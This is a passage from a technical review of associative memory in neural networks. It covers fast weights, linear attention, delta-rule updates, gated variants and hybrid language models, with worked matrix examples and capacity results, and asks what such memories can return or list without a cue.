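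They also point out that wandering at random among the memories produces roughly the same kind of growth. Square-root growth in the data is therefore only weak evidence for loops. The factor of 2.17 is a more demanding prediction, but participants in the online experiment had a time limit of 1.5 to 10.5 minutes, which could also have ended their recall.

The models also differ in how they handle mistakes. Naim and colleagues ignored any word that was not on the list, and their model can't produce one. The latching network does jump to memories outside the list, because all 200 of its memories use the same connections. If the count ends at the first such error or repetition, the network's score levels off at around eight items, however long the list. Ryom and colleagues found the same limit in 40 people who had to recall the positions of dots on a grid. When the researchers ignored errors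 and repetitions, the same people's scores grew roughly with the square root of the number of dots.

### How much is missing

These models show that a memory can list part of its contents without an outside cue for each item, but the process doesn't indicate how large that part is. In the six-word example, recall ended in the same loop whether it had found four words or all six. Detecting the repetition can show that the run is over, but not whether violin and key were missed.

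The length of the list is also a poor guide to the size of the memory. If one run yields 22 items, the law gives an estimate of about 100 items in memory, but it describes an average, and single runs vary widely. The probabilities behind the law imply that a memory of 50 items yields 22 or more about one time in five, and a memory of 400 yields 22 or fewer nearly as often.

Several runs are more informative. If a second run brings up new items, the first was incomplete, and Tulving's three tests in 1967 showed this kind of variation in people. Agreement between two runs proves less, because both may have ended up in the same loop. (People can feel sure that they know a name they cannot produce, but that is a feeling about one particular name and doesn't tell them how many others they have missed.)

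### Context as the cue

One objection to the simple model is that people don't rely only on the last word they recalled. Category names also help them, and *Inhibition in recall from cueing with recall targets* (1973) reports a result that is hard to explain if each recalled word cues the next. People given category names and some of the words recalled fewer of the remaining words than people given only the category names. If words were the main cues for each other, the extra words should have helped. The proposed explanation is that each category controls access to its words, so strengthening some of them makes the others harder to recall. Naim and colleagues used random words without announced categories, so the 1973 result doesn't directly contradict theirs, but it suggests that their rule applies only to some kinds of list.

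Even when the words on a list are random, people tend to recall neighbouring words one after another, more often forwards than backwards. Fixed similarities between items cannot produce this pattern, so Recanatesi and colleagues had to add connections between neighbouring items to reproduce it.

Retrieved-context models start from a different cue. In Lohnas (2024), in *A Retrieved Context Model of Serial Recall and Free Recall*, the cue is a vector called the context, a blend of recent items in which older ones fade. Each new word changes it a little:

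new context = ρ × old context + β × the word's own contribution.

Here β sets how fast the context changes, and ρ keeps the vector at length 1. As the list is presented, the model stores each word in a matrix under the context that came just before it. The matrix is the familiar sum of grids, with contexts as keys and words as values. The model also adds associations between words of similar meaning.

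To recall a word, the model multiplies the matrix by the current context, which gives every word an activation. It then picks a word at random, favouring those with high activations. The model retrieves the chosen word's earlier context and blends it into the current one, which changes the next query. After recalling "fork", for example, the model is more likely to recall the words studied soon after it, because "fork" was part of the context under which the model stored them. This explains the tendency to move forwards.

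Context also supplies a starting point. The simple model has to pick its first item at random, but the context model can use the context left over at the end of the list as its first query. It still doesn't produce the list from the matrix alone, because it needs a separate context vector and an output with one entry for each word, which amounts to a dictionary of possible answers.

After recalling j words, the model stops with probability θₛ × exp(j × θᵣ), where θₛ and θᵣ are adjustable parameters, so stopping becomes more likely with each word recalled. This probability doesn't depend on how many words remain. With the same parameters, the model is equally likely to stop after the tenth word whether two words or two hundred are left in memory.

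## Fast weights and linear attention, 1987 to 2021

In the matrix memories of the 1970s and 1980s, researchers chose the patterns and a fixed rule stored them. A network that uses such a matrix as short-term memory while processing its input has to determine what to store. Between 1987 and 2021, researchers gradually came to use the network's slow weights to determine this, and then found that a simplified transformer works the same way.

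### Two weights on every connection

In *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, Hinton and Plaut (1987) gave each connection a slow weight and a fast weight, and the network used their sum. The slow weight held long-term knowledge, while the fast weight changed quickly and decayed towards zero. One of several possible uses they listed for this temporary memory was to let a network interrupt a procedure, use the same units for a subprocedure, and then recover its place from the fast weights.

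Hinton and Plaut's simulation used fast weights to repair old memories. A network learned 100 random pairs of ten-bit patterns over 1,300 sweeps, by which time the slow weights held all the knowledge. It then learned five new pairs without rehearsing the old ones, which damaged its memory of them. When the network was retrained on some of the old pairs, the others at first improved almost as much, even if it rehearsed only 10 of the 100. Each pair is spread over many connections, so rehearsing a few pushes all the weights back towards their earlier values. The fast weights supply this correction, and the new pairs return once the correction has decayed.

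The training algorithm updated these fast weights using the correct answers that the experimenters supplied. Irie and Gershman point out that it treated both kinds of weight alike except for their learning rates. A network like this can't store an input merely by processing it.

### A network that writes another network's weights

*Learning Temporary Variable Binding with Dynamic Links* (Schmidhuber, 1991) uses two networks. At each time step, the slow network receives an input and outputs changes to the weights of the fast network, which produces the answer. Training adjusts only the slow network. The algorithm traces each error in the answer back through the fast weights to the slow weights that produced them, so the slow network learns to store whatever reduces later errors.

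Schmidhuber described two ways to specify the weight changes. The slow network can have one output for every fast weight, so a fast network with 100 inputs and 100 outputs requires 10,000. Or it can have one output for each unit where a connection starts (FROM) and one for each unit where a connection ends (TO), for a total of 200. Each weight then changes by the product of the outputs for the two units it connects. The older matrix memories used the same storage rule, but here the slow network generates the vectors. Irie and Schmidhuber (2022), in *Learning to Control Rapidly Changing Synaptic Connections*, note that researchers now speak of keys and values instead of FROM and TO.

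The student Klaus Bergner ran an experiment in which the system had to remember where a car was parked. The fast network had a single input unit, called WHERE-IS-MY-CAR?, and one output unit for each of three parking slots. When the driver parked, the slow network briefly received a signal for the right slot. It also received random distracting signals at every step. After an unpredictable delay, the experimenter switched on the fast network's input unit. Within 6,000 time steps of training, the system had learned to answer with an error of at most 0.05 for 100 steps in a row.

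This version used one output per fast weight, and its whole memory was three weights leading from the question unit, so switching that unit on retrieved everything in the memory. With only one key, "what goes with X?" and "what does the memory contain?" have the same answer. The answers differ once a second key is added.

Schmidhuber used weights as memory mainly to store information more efficiently. His 1992 journal article *Learning To Control Fast-Weight Memories* suggests that a single weight may be enough to hold information that would otherwise occupy a whole unit. A layer with 100 inputs and 100 outputs has 10,000 weights, so the potential saving is large.

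In the simplest form of the design, as Irie and Schmidhuber present it, the fast network receives the current input directly, with no separate query, so it can retrieve only what matches that input. Later versions borrowed from transformers a set of slow weights that compute a query, so that the word "it", for example, can retrieve something stored under a quite different key.

### Storing every hidden state

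In *Using Fast Weights to Attend to the Recent Past* (2016), Ba, Hinton and colleagues added fast weights to a recurrent network, which carries a vector of unit activities, the hidden state, from one step to the next. After each step, the network multiplies the fast weights by 0.95 and adds half the outer product of the hidden state with itself, so the hidden state is both key and value. The slow weights no longer control whether the network writes, although training still shapes the hidden states it stores. An entry fades to half its strength after about 14 steps and to a tenth after about 45.

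The network reads from its fast weights by passing a preliminary version of its next hidden state through them one or more times. Ba and colleagues tested this on strings such as "c9k8j3f1??c", where the right answer is 9 because 9 followed the first c. They trained on 100,000 strings and tested on 20,000. With 20 hidden units, the network with fast weights made errors on 1.8 percent of the strings, against 60.8 percent for a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a common recurrent design that keeps its memory in unit activities. With 50 units the LSTM's error rate fell to 1.9 percent, and with 100 both networks made no errors. Fast weights have an advantage when units are few, partly because 20 units come with 400 fast weights. Every test string ended in a cue, so the experiment didn't test whether either network could list its pairs.

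Ba and colleagues showed that the fast weights have the same effect as keeping a list of past hidden states. Reading the matrix gives the sum of those states, each multiplied by its dot product with the current state and by its decay factor. In simulations with short sequences, working from the list took less computation than building the matrix and made training in batches easier.

### From attention to a running sum

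Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, set out the same equivalence for transformers. For each new token (a word or word fragment), a transformer computes a key, a value and a query and adds the key and value to its cache. The output at token t is a weighted average of the values so far, where the value vⱼ gets the share

exp(kⱼ·qₜ) / [exp(k₁·qₜ) + … + exp(kₜ·qₜ)].

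The softmax is the step that turns the dot products into these shares. Removing it changes the calculation as follows:

1. Each value is now multiplied by the plain dot product, so the output is v₁(k₁·qₜ) + … + vₜ(kₜ·qₜ).
2. Each term vⱼ(kⱼ·qₜ) equals the grid vⱼkⱼᵀ multiplied by qₜ. (The notation vkᵀ means the same as v⊗k.)
3. Every term now ends in the same query, which can be moved outside the sum: (v₁k₁ᵀ + … + vₜkₜᵀ)qₜ.
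4. The sum in brackets is a matrix of fixed size. Calling it Sₜ gives

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ, with output Sₜqₜ.

Suppose a cache holds the two items from the first example, (2,1) under the key (1,0) and (0,3) under the key (0,1), and the query is (0.9, 0.1). Without the softmax, the cache returns 0.9×(2,1) + 0.1×(0,3) = (1.8, 1.2), the same result the matrix S returned for this query.

An engineer can therefore run the same trained model in two ways. One keeps every key and value, which lets the computer process all positions of a text at once during training. The other keeps only S, which is more efficient when the model writes one token at a time. Apart from rounding errors, the outputs are identical, including anything the model writes about its own memory. A reader therefore can't tell from the model's self-reports whether the computer holds a list of its items. Irie and Gershman also conclude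 that, without the softmax, even an endlessly growing cache can do no more than the fixed-size matrix.

### The normaliser

A year earlier, Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020), in *Transformers are RNNs*, had derived a version that keeps the shares. The exponential stands in the way of a running sum, because writing exp(k·q) as a dot product between a function of k and a function of q takes vectors of infinite length. They replaced it with φ(k)·φ(q), where φ changes each entry x to x + 1 if x is positive and to eˣ otherwise. All the entries of φ(k) are then positive, so the shares are too. This is linear attention, and it needs two running sums:

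Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜφ(kₜ)ᵀ
zₜ = zₜ₋₁ + φ(kₜ).

The output is Sₜφ(qₜ) divided by zₜ·φ(qₜ), where the normaliser zₜ is the sum of the transformed keys. The division makes the shares add up to one.

In the example, φ turns the keys (1,0) and (0,1) into (2,1) and (1,2). S becomes [[4,2],[5,7]], and z becomes (3,3). For the query (1,0), the matrix returns (10,17), and dividing by z · φ(q) = 9 gives about (1.1, 1.9), a blend of 5/9 of the matching value and 4/9 of the other. The crosstalk is large because the transformed keys are no longer at right angles. Training can reduce it by producing keys that overlap less after φ is applied. With the keys (3,−3) and (−3,3), a query equal to either key gives the matching value a share of about 98 percent.

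Without a cue, the normalised example returns the average of the two values, as softmax attention did, instead of zero, because φ turns the query (0,0) into (1,1).

The normaliser, z, is a sum of keys. Goodrich and Mitzenmacher's listable table also stores sums of keys, but it spreads its items over many cells, while linear attention adds all its keys to a single z. After the first token, z is that token's transformed key. After two tokens with different values and transformed keys in different directions, infinitely many pairs of items give the same S and z, although z rules out some pairs that S alone would allow. z·φ(q) could also serve as a familiarity signal. According to Irie and Gershman, later models in this family work well without a normaliser, so many of them have only S.

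The main attraction of linear attention was speed. Softmax attention compares each new token with all earlier ones, whereas linear attention does the same amount of work at every step. Katharopoulos and colleagues reported predictions up to 4,000 times faster on very long sequences, with similar performance to an ordinary transformer on image generation and speech recognition. Linear attention did worse on language tasks. Schlag and colleagues found that a linear transformer scored 26.8 on English-to-German translation, against 27.7 for the standard design (higher is better).

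### The cache and the state

If keys and values have 64 entries each, a cache grows by 128 numbers with every token. The matrix S stays at 64 × 64 = 4,096 numbers. The cache exceeds that size after 32 tokens, and after 10,000 tokens it holds more than 300 times as many numbers as S.

Softmax attention also returns content only in response to a query, but its cache keeps the entries separate and in order, so a model can learn to go through them. Suppose part of each key encodes the token's content and part encodes its position in the text. A query that matches position 1 and leaves the content part at zero gives nearly all the attention weight to the first entry. Once the model has written that word, its slow weights can compute a query for position 2, and so on, so the user doesn't have to supply a cue for each word. The model must learn to form these queries. It must also recognise where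 the text ends, because the attention weights always add up to one and a query for a position past the last token still returns something.

Storing entries separately doesn't automatically let the model count them. If the keys had no position information and every entry appeared in the cache twice, each copy would get half the original attention weight, and every query would return the same output as before. The cache also may not cover everything the model has read, since in practice it has a maximum length and the model discards older entries.

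A linear matrix can also return items by position if the text is short. If the position codes are orthogonal, S returns each value without crosstalk, but 64-dimensional keys have room for at most 64 such codes, even if they contain nothing else. With the softmax, two dimensions are enough in principle for any number of positions. The codes can be points around a circle, because the code that points in the same direction as the query always has the largest dot product with it, and a longer query vector increases that code's share of the softmax weight. Only arithmetic precision limits how close together the points can be. In a long text, therefore, a model with a cache can go through its entries by position, while a model with only a linear matrix soon retrieves mixtures of values.

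### Modern Hopfield networks

The same algebraic difference distinguishes the Hopfield network of 1982 from its modern successors. Apart from a constant, the energy of the 1982 network is minus half the sum of the squared dot products between its current state and each stored pattern. Squaring a dot product gives products of pairs of entries, so the sum over patterns fits into one matrix, and the patterns are no longer needed. Krotov and Hopfield (2016) replaced the square with functions that grow faster, which made the stored patterns easier to tell apart. Later versions use the exponential. As with the softmax, the sum no longer fits into a fixed-size matrix, so the network has to store each pattern separately.

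A modern Hopfield network with an exponential interaction function takes the dot product of its current state with every stored pattern, converts the results to weights with a softmax, and uses the weighted average of the patterns as its new state. Irie and Gershman note that softmax attention is one step of this process, a result they credit to Ramsauer and colleagues (2021). The query is the starting state and the keys are the stored patterns, but attention averages the values paired with the keys instead of the keys themselves.

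Suppose the network stores (1,1,−1,−1) and (1,−1,1,−1), and the cue is (1,1,−1,1), which is the first pattern with its last entry wrong. The dot products are 2 and −2, so the shares are about 0.98 and 0.02. The new state is roughly (1, 0.96, −0.96, −1), so one step has corrected the error. If the network starts from the first pattern's reversal, (−1,−1,1,1), it moves to the second pattern, whereas in the 1982 network the reversal of a pattern was always as stable as the pattern itself.

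The number of random patterns such a network can hold grows exponentially with pattern length, but each pattern takes up its own row. Softmax attention is thus an associative memory in that it completes a pattern from a fragment, but it stores items separately, without superposition. The ambiguity between lists comes from adding items together, and needing a cue for retrieval doesn't by itself create it.

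### How many keys fit

Schlag and colleagues inferred that linear attention has the same capacity limit as the older matrix memories. At most d transformed keys can be at right angles to one another in d dimensions, so a text with more than d tokens may exceed the memory's capacity.

No storage rule lets a matrix return arbitrary values exactly for more than d keys, because at least one key is then a weighted sum of others. If k₃ = k₁ + k₂, for instance, any matrix that returns v₁ and v₂ correctly must return v₁ + v₂ for k₃, even if v₃ is different. But a language model can often pick the right word from an approximate value, and later capacity results showed that a matrix can hold more items than it has dimensions when that is enough.

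A φ with more output entries raises the limit. Schlag and colleagues proposed deterministic parameter-free projection (DPFP), which in its simplest form turns a vector with two entries into one with four. Each new entry corresponds to one quadrant of the plane and is zero for keys in the other three. The keys (1,1), (−1,1), (−1,−1) and (1,−1) can therefore store the numbers 10, 20, 30 and 40 without interfering with each other.

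| Store | Numbers kept | Result for the key (1,1) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain matrix, no φ | 2 | −40 |
| Matrix with DPFP | 4 | 10 |
| Cache with softmax, query (5,5) | 12 | 10.00 |

The plain matrix fails because the key (−1,−1) points in the opposite direction from the query, so its value is subtracted from the result. With DPFP, each key has its own column, and the matrix is the four stored numbers side by side. An outside reader who knows φ could read the numbers directly, unless two keys share a quadrant.

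To test the limit, Schlag and colleagues trained models on random key-value pairs. Each model read a sequence in which every key appeared once, then received one of the keys as a query and had to return its value. The keys had 64 dimensions before φ, and the number of pairs rose from 20 to 600 in steps of 20. For each number, they trained a fresh model until its error fell below 0.001 or stopped improving, then tested it on every key in 20 new sequences.

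| Memory | Dimensions after φ | Where errors began |
|---|---|---|
| Linear attention of Katharopoulos and colleagues | 64 | about 60 pairs |
| DPFP, three sizes | 128, 256 and 384 | near each of those numbers |
| Softmax attention | no fixed limit | trouble converging fully above 500 pairs |

A third kind of φ, which uses random numbers to approximate the softmax, never reached zero error. The close match between dimensions and errors supports the argument, but the task was unusually strict because the values were all at right angles to each other, the models were scored on squared error, and every pair counted equally. Modeling text is less strict, and Schlag and colleagues also trained linear transformers on Wikipedia articles in segments of 256 words, with only 16 key dimensions in each matrix. Their test perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next words that would leave the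 same uncertainty, was 38.3, against 34.1 for a standard transformer. With 16 times as many words as dimensions, the model was worse but still usable, helped by having eight such matrices in each of its 16 layers.

Performance was much worse when Schlag and colleagues, using a larger model, carried the matrix over from one segment to the next instead of clearing it. Perplexity rose above 260, compared with 33.0 for the same design on segments of 384 words. Every old item was still in the sum, and the network had no way to remove any.

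A second set of random sequences tested what happens when a key receives a new value. Each sequence had 40 pairs drawn from 20 keys and 20 values, and the right answer was the latest value. If a matrix stores (2,1) and then (5,5) under the key (1,0), adding them makes it return (7,6) for that key, which is neither value. A cache keeps both pairs, so the model can still pick the later one if the keys also encode position. As expected, models that only added new items failed this test. Schlag and colleagues therefore replaced plain addition with the delta rule, which looks up the value the matrix returns for a key and writes only the difference between that and the new value.

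## Delta-rule networks and what they can return, 2021 to 2026

In 2021, Schlag and colleagues replaced plain addition with the delta rule for updating fast-weight memory, and language models such as Qwen3.5 and Kimi Linear now use it. The rule lets a network correct a stored value, but the correction can erase all trace of the earlier one.

### One step of learning per token

The delta rule treats storage as a small learning problem. When a key k and a value v arrive, the matrix S already returns something for that key, namely Sk. The retrieval error is the difference between Sk and v, and half its squared length is

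L(S) = ½‖Sk − v‖².

The rule takes one step towards a smaller error:

1. The entry of S in row i and column j affects only entry i of Sk, in proportion to entry j of the key. Raising it therefore changes L at the rate (Sk − v)ᵢ × kⱼ.
2. Together these rates form the grid (Sk − v)kᵀ. This is the gradient, the direction in which the error grows fastest.
3. A step of size β in the opposite direction gives

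S_new = S + β(v − Sk)kᵀ.

The delta-rule update has the same form as the additive write, except that the network stores the write residual v − Sk instead of v. The slow weights compute the writing strength β for each token, usually as a number between 0 and 1.

Suppose S = [[2,0],[1,3]] and the network writes the value (5,5) under the key (1,0) at full strength, β = 1. Before the write, S returns (2,1) for this key, so the residual is (3,4). Multiplying the residual by the key gives the grid [[3,0],[4,0]], and adding this grid to S gives [[5,0],[5,3]]. The key (1,0) now returns (5,5), whereas with plain addition it would return (7,6). The key (0,1) still returns (0,3).

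The replacement is exact only because the key has length 1. *One Token, Many Lessons* (Song and Chen, 2026) shows that a write leaves 1 − β‖k‖² times the residual. For the key (1,1), whose squared length is 2, a write with β = 1 leaves −1 times the residual, so the new answer misses by the same amount as the old one in the opposite direction. Designers therefore usually scale keys to length 1. With such keys, β = 0 changes nothing and β = ½ makes the key return (3.5, 3), halfway between the old value and the new one.

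### What an overwrite destroys

The network would also have reached [[5,0],[5,3]] if it had stored (5,5) under (1,0) from the start, so querying the matrix or inspecting it directly can't reveal that the value changed. Suppose a text schedules a meeting for noon and later moves it to three. A matrix that has fully replaced noon with three supports the answer "three", but not "three, and it used to be noon".

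With addition, someone who knew that (5,5) came last could subtract it from (7,6) to recover the old value, (2,1). A full-strength delta write erases the old value, so subtraction cannot recover it. At lower strengths, part of the old value remains, mixed with the new one. A language model also has many such matrices, and if the text mentioned the change, another matrix may have stored it as a separate item.

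A write also disturbs items with similar keys. Suppose a matrix holds only the value (2,1) under the key (1,0), and the network writes (5,5) under (0.6, 0.8) at full strength. The new key returns exactly (5,5), but the old one now returns (4.28, 3.64), which is 0.64 of the old value plus 0.6 of the new one. *Q-Delta* (Park, Kim and Park, 2026) derives the general form, in which the state remains a sum of the stored values, each attached to a key that later writes have altered. Here, (2,1) is now attached to (0.64, −0.48) instead of (1,0). An outside reader who managed to separate the items would therefore find the altered keys, not the original ones.

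### Gates for forgetting, erasing and writing

Later designs add further numbers, called gates, that give the slow weights more control over each write. Gated DeltaNet multiplies the whole state by a decay α before it applies the delta rule, so everything stored there fades unless the network renews it. Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) gives each column of S its own decay.

In both designs, β still sets how much of the old value to remove as well as how much of the new one to add. Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz (2026), in *Gated DeltaNet-2*, separate the two decisions. Their erase gate b has one number for each entry of the key, and their write gate w has one for each entry of the value. If S̄ is the state after decay and ⊙ means multiplying two vectors entry by entry, the write is

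S_new = S̄ + (w⊙v − S̄(b⊙k))kᵀ.

The table shows what each design can do when it writes (5,5) under (1,0) into [[2,0],[1,3]]. Trained gates can come close to 0 and 1 but don't reach them.

| Design | Gate settings | New state | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | β = 1 | [[5,0],[5,3]] | replaces the first value |
| Gated DeltaNet | β = 1, decay 0.5 | [[5,0],[5,1.5]] | also halves the second value |
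| KDA | β = 1, decay 0.5 for column one, 1 for column two | [[5,0],[5,3]] | spares the second value |
| Gated DeltaNet-2 | no decay, erase 1, write 0 | [[0,0],[0,3]] | deletes the first value |
| Gated DeltaNet-2 | no decay, erase 0, write 1 | [[7,0],[6,3]] | adds, as in linear attention |

After a deletion, the key (1,0) returns (0,0), just as it would if the network had never stored anything under it. The state therefore can't be used to distinguish "I have forgotten that" from "I never read that". Decay similarly obscures when a value was stored, because (0, 1.5) could be a faded (0,3) or a newly stored (0, 1.5).

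Separating the gates also caused a problem, which *Stable Gated DeltaNet-2* (Zhang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) traces to the erase step. The network looks up old content with the gated key b⊙k but subtracts it along the full key k. Suppose the state is the single row (0.8, −0.6), so the key (0.6, 0.8) returns 0, and the write gate is closed. With an erase gate of (1, 0), the gated key is (0.6, 0) and returns 0.48. The network subtracts 0.48 times the full key, leaving the row (0.512, −0.984). The full key now returns −0.48, although there was nothing under it to erase.

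Zhang and colleagues proved that a state can grow without limit in this way after a single write. In their experiments on 64,000-token texts, 3 of 8 pretraining runs broke down. They replayed one failure and found that the state had collapsed almost entirely into one direction before its numbers became too large for the computer to represent. Another run finished normally even though one entry of its state had reached about 3 × 10³⁶. Their fix makes the network erase along the same direction it reads along. In models without ordinary attention layers, it raised the average score on RULER, a benchmark of retrieval from long texts, by 6.8 points at 128,000 tokens.

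### Hybrid models

Most large models with such layers are hybrids, which mix them with ordinary attention layers. *ReaDy* (2026), which presents a method for speeding up text generation in hybrids, describes how the recurrent layers keep states of fixed size while the attention layers keep caches that grow. *On State Reduction in Linear Attention* (Nazari and Rusch, 2026) says that large hybrids consist mainly of linear layers, with only a few softmax layers in between.

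In *SINKSTATE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) examined three hybrid models. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B has Gated DeltaNet layers, and Moonshot AI's Kimi-Linear-48B (2025) has KDA layers. Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano-4B uses Mamba-2 layers, which have decay but no delta rule. Jiang and colleagues also count Kimi K3, Qwen3.8, Nemotron 3 Ultra and GLM-5.3-Flash among the leading hybrids.

A hybrid's ability to recite the items in a text is no evidence that its fixed-size states can list them, because its caches hold the tokens separately. If a meeting in the text is rescheduled, the caches can also keep both the old and new times when a delta-rule layer has kept only the new one.

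### How many pairs one matrix can return

The limit of d exact values for a matrix with d columns doesn't apply when a model only has to pick the right word from a vocabulary. Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, calculated how many associations a matrix can hold in that case. They used n keys and n possible answers, all random vectors with d entries. The matrix multiplies a key, and each possible answer's score is its dot product with the result. Top-1 retrieval requires the right answer to have the highest score for every key.

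The limit depends on the luckiest wrong answer. If the right answer scores about 1, a typical wrong answer scores around √n/d, above or below zero. The highest of n such scores is larger by a factor of about √(2 ln n), where ln is the natural logarithm. It catches up with the right answer when

√(2n ln n)/d = 1, or d² = 2n ln n.

Barnfield and colleagues proved that this rough estimate gives the true threshold for very large memories. If d² is a little above 2n ln n, a matrix that retrieves every answer almost certainly exists. Almost certainly none exists if d² is a little below that, so a better delta rule can't raise the limit.

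They also studied listwise retrieval, in which the right answer only has to be among the best-scoring candidates. The following figures use their formulas with d = 128, a size found in current models.

| What counts as retrieval | Associations in a 128 × 128 matrix |
|---|---|
| The exact value, whatever it is | 128 |
| Right answer ranked first, with plain addition | at least about 350 |
| Right answer ranked first, with the best possible matrix | about 1,160 |
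| Right answer in the top 1 percent, a list of 20 | about 2,000 |
| Right answer in the top 10 percent, a list of 400 | about 4,000 |

The formulas describe very large memories, so the figures are only approximate at this size. A correction that Barnfield and colleagues conjecture would raise the figure of 1,160 to about 1,800. The listwise figures allow a small fraction of keys to fail. Reaching the top-1 threshold requires a procedure that stores most pairs by addition and then repairs the ones that come out wrong. This procedure needs all the pairs at once, which a network that reads a text token by token doesn't have. The formulas also assume random keys, and the keys of real text are not random.

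Both the key and the candidate answers come from outside the matrix, so even the largest of these numbers doesn't count items the matrix could list. At 2,000 associations, the matrix can support a shortlist of answers to "what goes with X?", but the top candidate will sometimes be wrong, and a model that outputs only that candidate gives no sign of this.

### How much of the state trained networks use

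Measurements of effective rank suggest that trained networks leave most of a state's capacity unused. The effective rank of a matrix is the sum of its squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. It equals the number of dimensions when all directions are equally strong and is close to 1 when one direction dominates. For the matrix [[2,0],[1,3]], it is 14/10.6, or about 1.3.

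Jiang and colleagues found that as their three hybrids read texts of 64,000 tokens, between 2 and 15 components, out of as many as 128, accounted for 99 percent of the state. The dominant directions changed little over the course of a text. The state was even more concentrated when the models read random tokens instead of books, so these directions can't mainly reflect what a text is about.

Such a state can still hold more items than its effective rank. After the overwrite, [[5,0],[5,3]] has an effective rank of 1.07, yet it returns both of its values perfectly. The remaining 1 percent of a state could likewise contain facts that matter only when they are queried. But an uneven state is less tolerant of imprecise queries. Nazari and Rusch proved that in the worst case it magnifies a relative error in the query by the ratio of its largest singular value to its smallest, which is 3.7 in this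 example.

Removing parts of the state tests more directly whether a model needs them. Nazari and Rusch found that they could often delete about half of a trained model's key and query entries, and the model predicted text only modestly worse. But average prediction is an easy test of memory, because many words can be guessed from the words just before them. In their tests on long texts, purely recurrent models had difficulty recalling distant items. The hybrid Qwen3.5 9B could still recall them, possibly because its attention layers had direct access to the text.

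The concentration also makes it harder for an outside reader to recover the keys by checking which dictionary entries lie in the space they span. In a trained model, the keys of thousands of tokens cluster in the same few directions, so this check would no longer separate them.

### Copying a text and recalling many pairs

Copying requires more memory than answering one question, because the network has to reproduce everything it read. A 128 × 128 matrix of 16-bit numbers holds 262,144 bits, and a random string from a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens takes 16 bits per token. No method can therefore recover every such string from the matrix if the strings are longer than 16,384 tokens. A model with many matrices has a higher but still fixed limit, whereas a cache grows with the string.

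A network can fail much earlier because of how it moves through the string. *Fast Weight Attention for Continual Learning* (Zhang, Ta and colleagues, 2026) stores each token's value under the key of the token before it, so the matrix records which token follows which. A network with this kind of memory could recite a string by using each retrieved token as the cue for the next. Suppose the string is A B C A D. The network stores B under A, C under B and A under C. Then it stores D under A, which replaces B. Starting from A, the recital goes to D and never reaches B or C, even though C is still in the matrix under B.

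Keys that also reflect earlier tokens can reduce such clashes. Song and Chen explain that in KDA and Gated DeltaNet-2, a short filter blends each key, value and query with those of the three tokens before it, so the two occurrences of A can have different keys. But the matrix then stores blends of neighbouring tokens, so even a perfect list of its items would not be a list of words.

Attention did better in the early experiments, including the 2021 tests by Schlag and colleagues. *Dual DeltaNet* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites 2024 work on copying, recall and retrieval from long texts, in which recurrent models were less precise than softmax attention in certain settings.

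Newer designs do better. Hatamizadeh and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and report that Gated DeltaNet-2 retrieved more than Mamba-2, Gated DeltaNet, KDA and Mamba-3. The gain was clearest when the model had to retrieve one of several competing facts hidden in a long text. Qian and colleagues report that their own design, at three sizes up to one billion parameters, had better overall results than Gated DeltaNet-2. *DART* (2026) improved recall of many pairs by keeping a separate state for each successive chunk of text, a compromise between one matrix and a full cache.

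Each of these results comes from the developers of the winning design, and most compare one fixed-state model with another. They show that fixed-state models retrieve more than they used to, but not that they retrieve as well as models with attention. The tests also supply the cue, so a high score is weak evidence of what a model could list without one.

### A novelty signal in every write

Every delta-rule write includes a check that would be useful for a self-report. To compute the residual, v − Sk, the network has to look up what the state S already returns for the key k. *PACE* (2026), a method for storing states in four-bit numbers, describes the residual as the part of the value v that the state doesn't already return, and *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) describes it as the part that the memory doesn't already predict. The residual is zero if the state already returns the incoming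 value, and it equals the whole value if the state returns nothing for the key.

The network uses the residual only to update the state. Its output, S_new q, has no separate term for novelty. After a full-strength write (β = 1), a query equal to the key returns v, whether v was new, repeated or a replacement for another value. At β = ½, a value written under an empty key comes back at half its size, while a repeated value comes back at full size. A later layer that also received v could in principle learn to detect repetition by comparing v with the output. This possibility follows from the algebra, which doesn't establish whether trained models do it.

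The key used for the check and the query used for the output can retrieve very different things. Park and colleagues compared the two results in a 340-million-parameter model they designed. The average cosine similarity between the results was only about 0.07, where 1 means two vectors point in the same direction and 0 means they are at right angles. The model also uses what the query retrieves when it writes to memory, but it doesn't send what the key retrieves to the output.

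### A question changes the memory it asks about

For each token of a question, a delta-rule layer writes to its state before reading from it. If the word X produces the same key in the question as it did in the text, and β is 1, the layer replaces the value stored under X with the value computed from the question's X. Asking "what goes with X?" would then erase the answer before the layer could read it. Training can prevent this by keeping β near zero for such words or by giving them different keys. An attention layer also stores the question, but it adds new rows to its cache and leaves the old ones intact.

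The layer applies the same update to the model's answer, because each word the model produces becomes its next input. If the answer leads the layer to write the stored value again under its old key, the residual is zero and the memory stays the same. If it leads the layer to write a wrong value under that key, the wrong value replaces the right one, and a second question would get the same wrong answer. Consistent answers are therefore weak evidence that a model is reporting what it originally stored.

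In the closest experiment, Jaber and Jaber (2026, *Memoir*) trained a network of about 82,000 parameters to recall values whose keys interfered with one another. The network took a variable number of internal steps before it answered. In one version, each step wrote to the fast weights, and in the other, the steps could only read them. After 240 training steps, recall averaged 0.52 with writing and 0.66 without it, and the read-only version did better in 10 of 12 paired runs. In a separate set of eight runs with 960 training steps each, both versions scored 1.00.

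Writing during thought slowed learning, but the network could still learn to recall everything on this task. Jaber and Jaber point out that the version that wrote during thought made about seven times as many writes as the other, so the number of writes may explain the slower learning better than their timing does. They didn't test whether the words of a question damage the stored information needed to answer it.

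### Dual DeltaNet and reading from the value side

A matrix that returns values for keys can also be multiplied the other way round, as Kosko showed, to get from values to keys. Some fast-weight designs do this while they write. Irie and Gershman list OjaNet, from 2022, which takes the new key and subtracts whatever the state returns for the new value before storing the rest. Dual DeltaNet performs an ordinary KDA write and then makes a second correction:

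1. It scales the new value to length 1, which gives v̂, and turns down some of its entries to produce a selector e.
2. It reads Sᵀe, a sum of the keys in the state, each multiplied by how well its value matches the selector.
3. It compares this sum with the new key multiplied by v·e, which is what the new pair alone would return.
4. It adds a fraction γ of the difference to the state, under the direction v̂.

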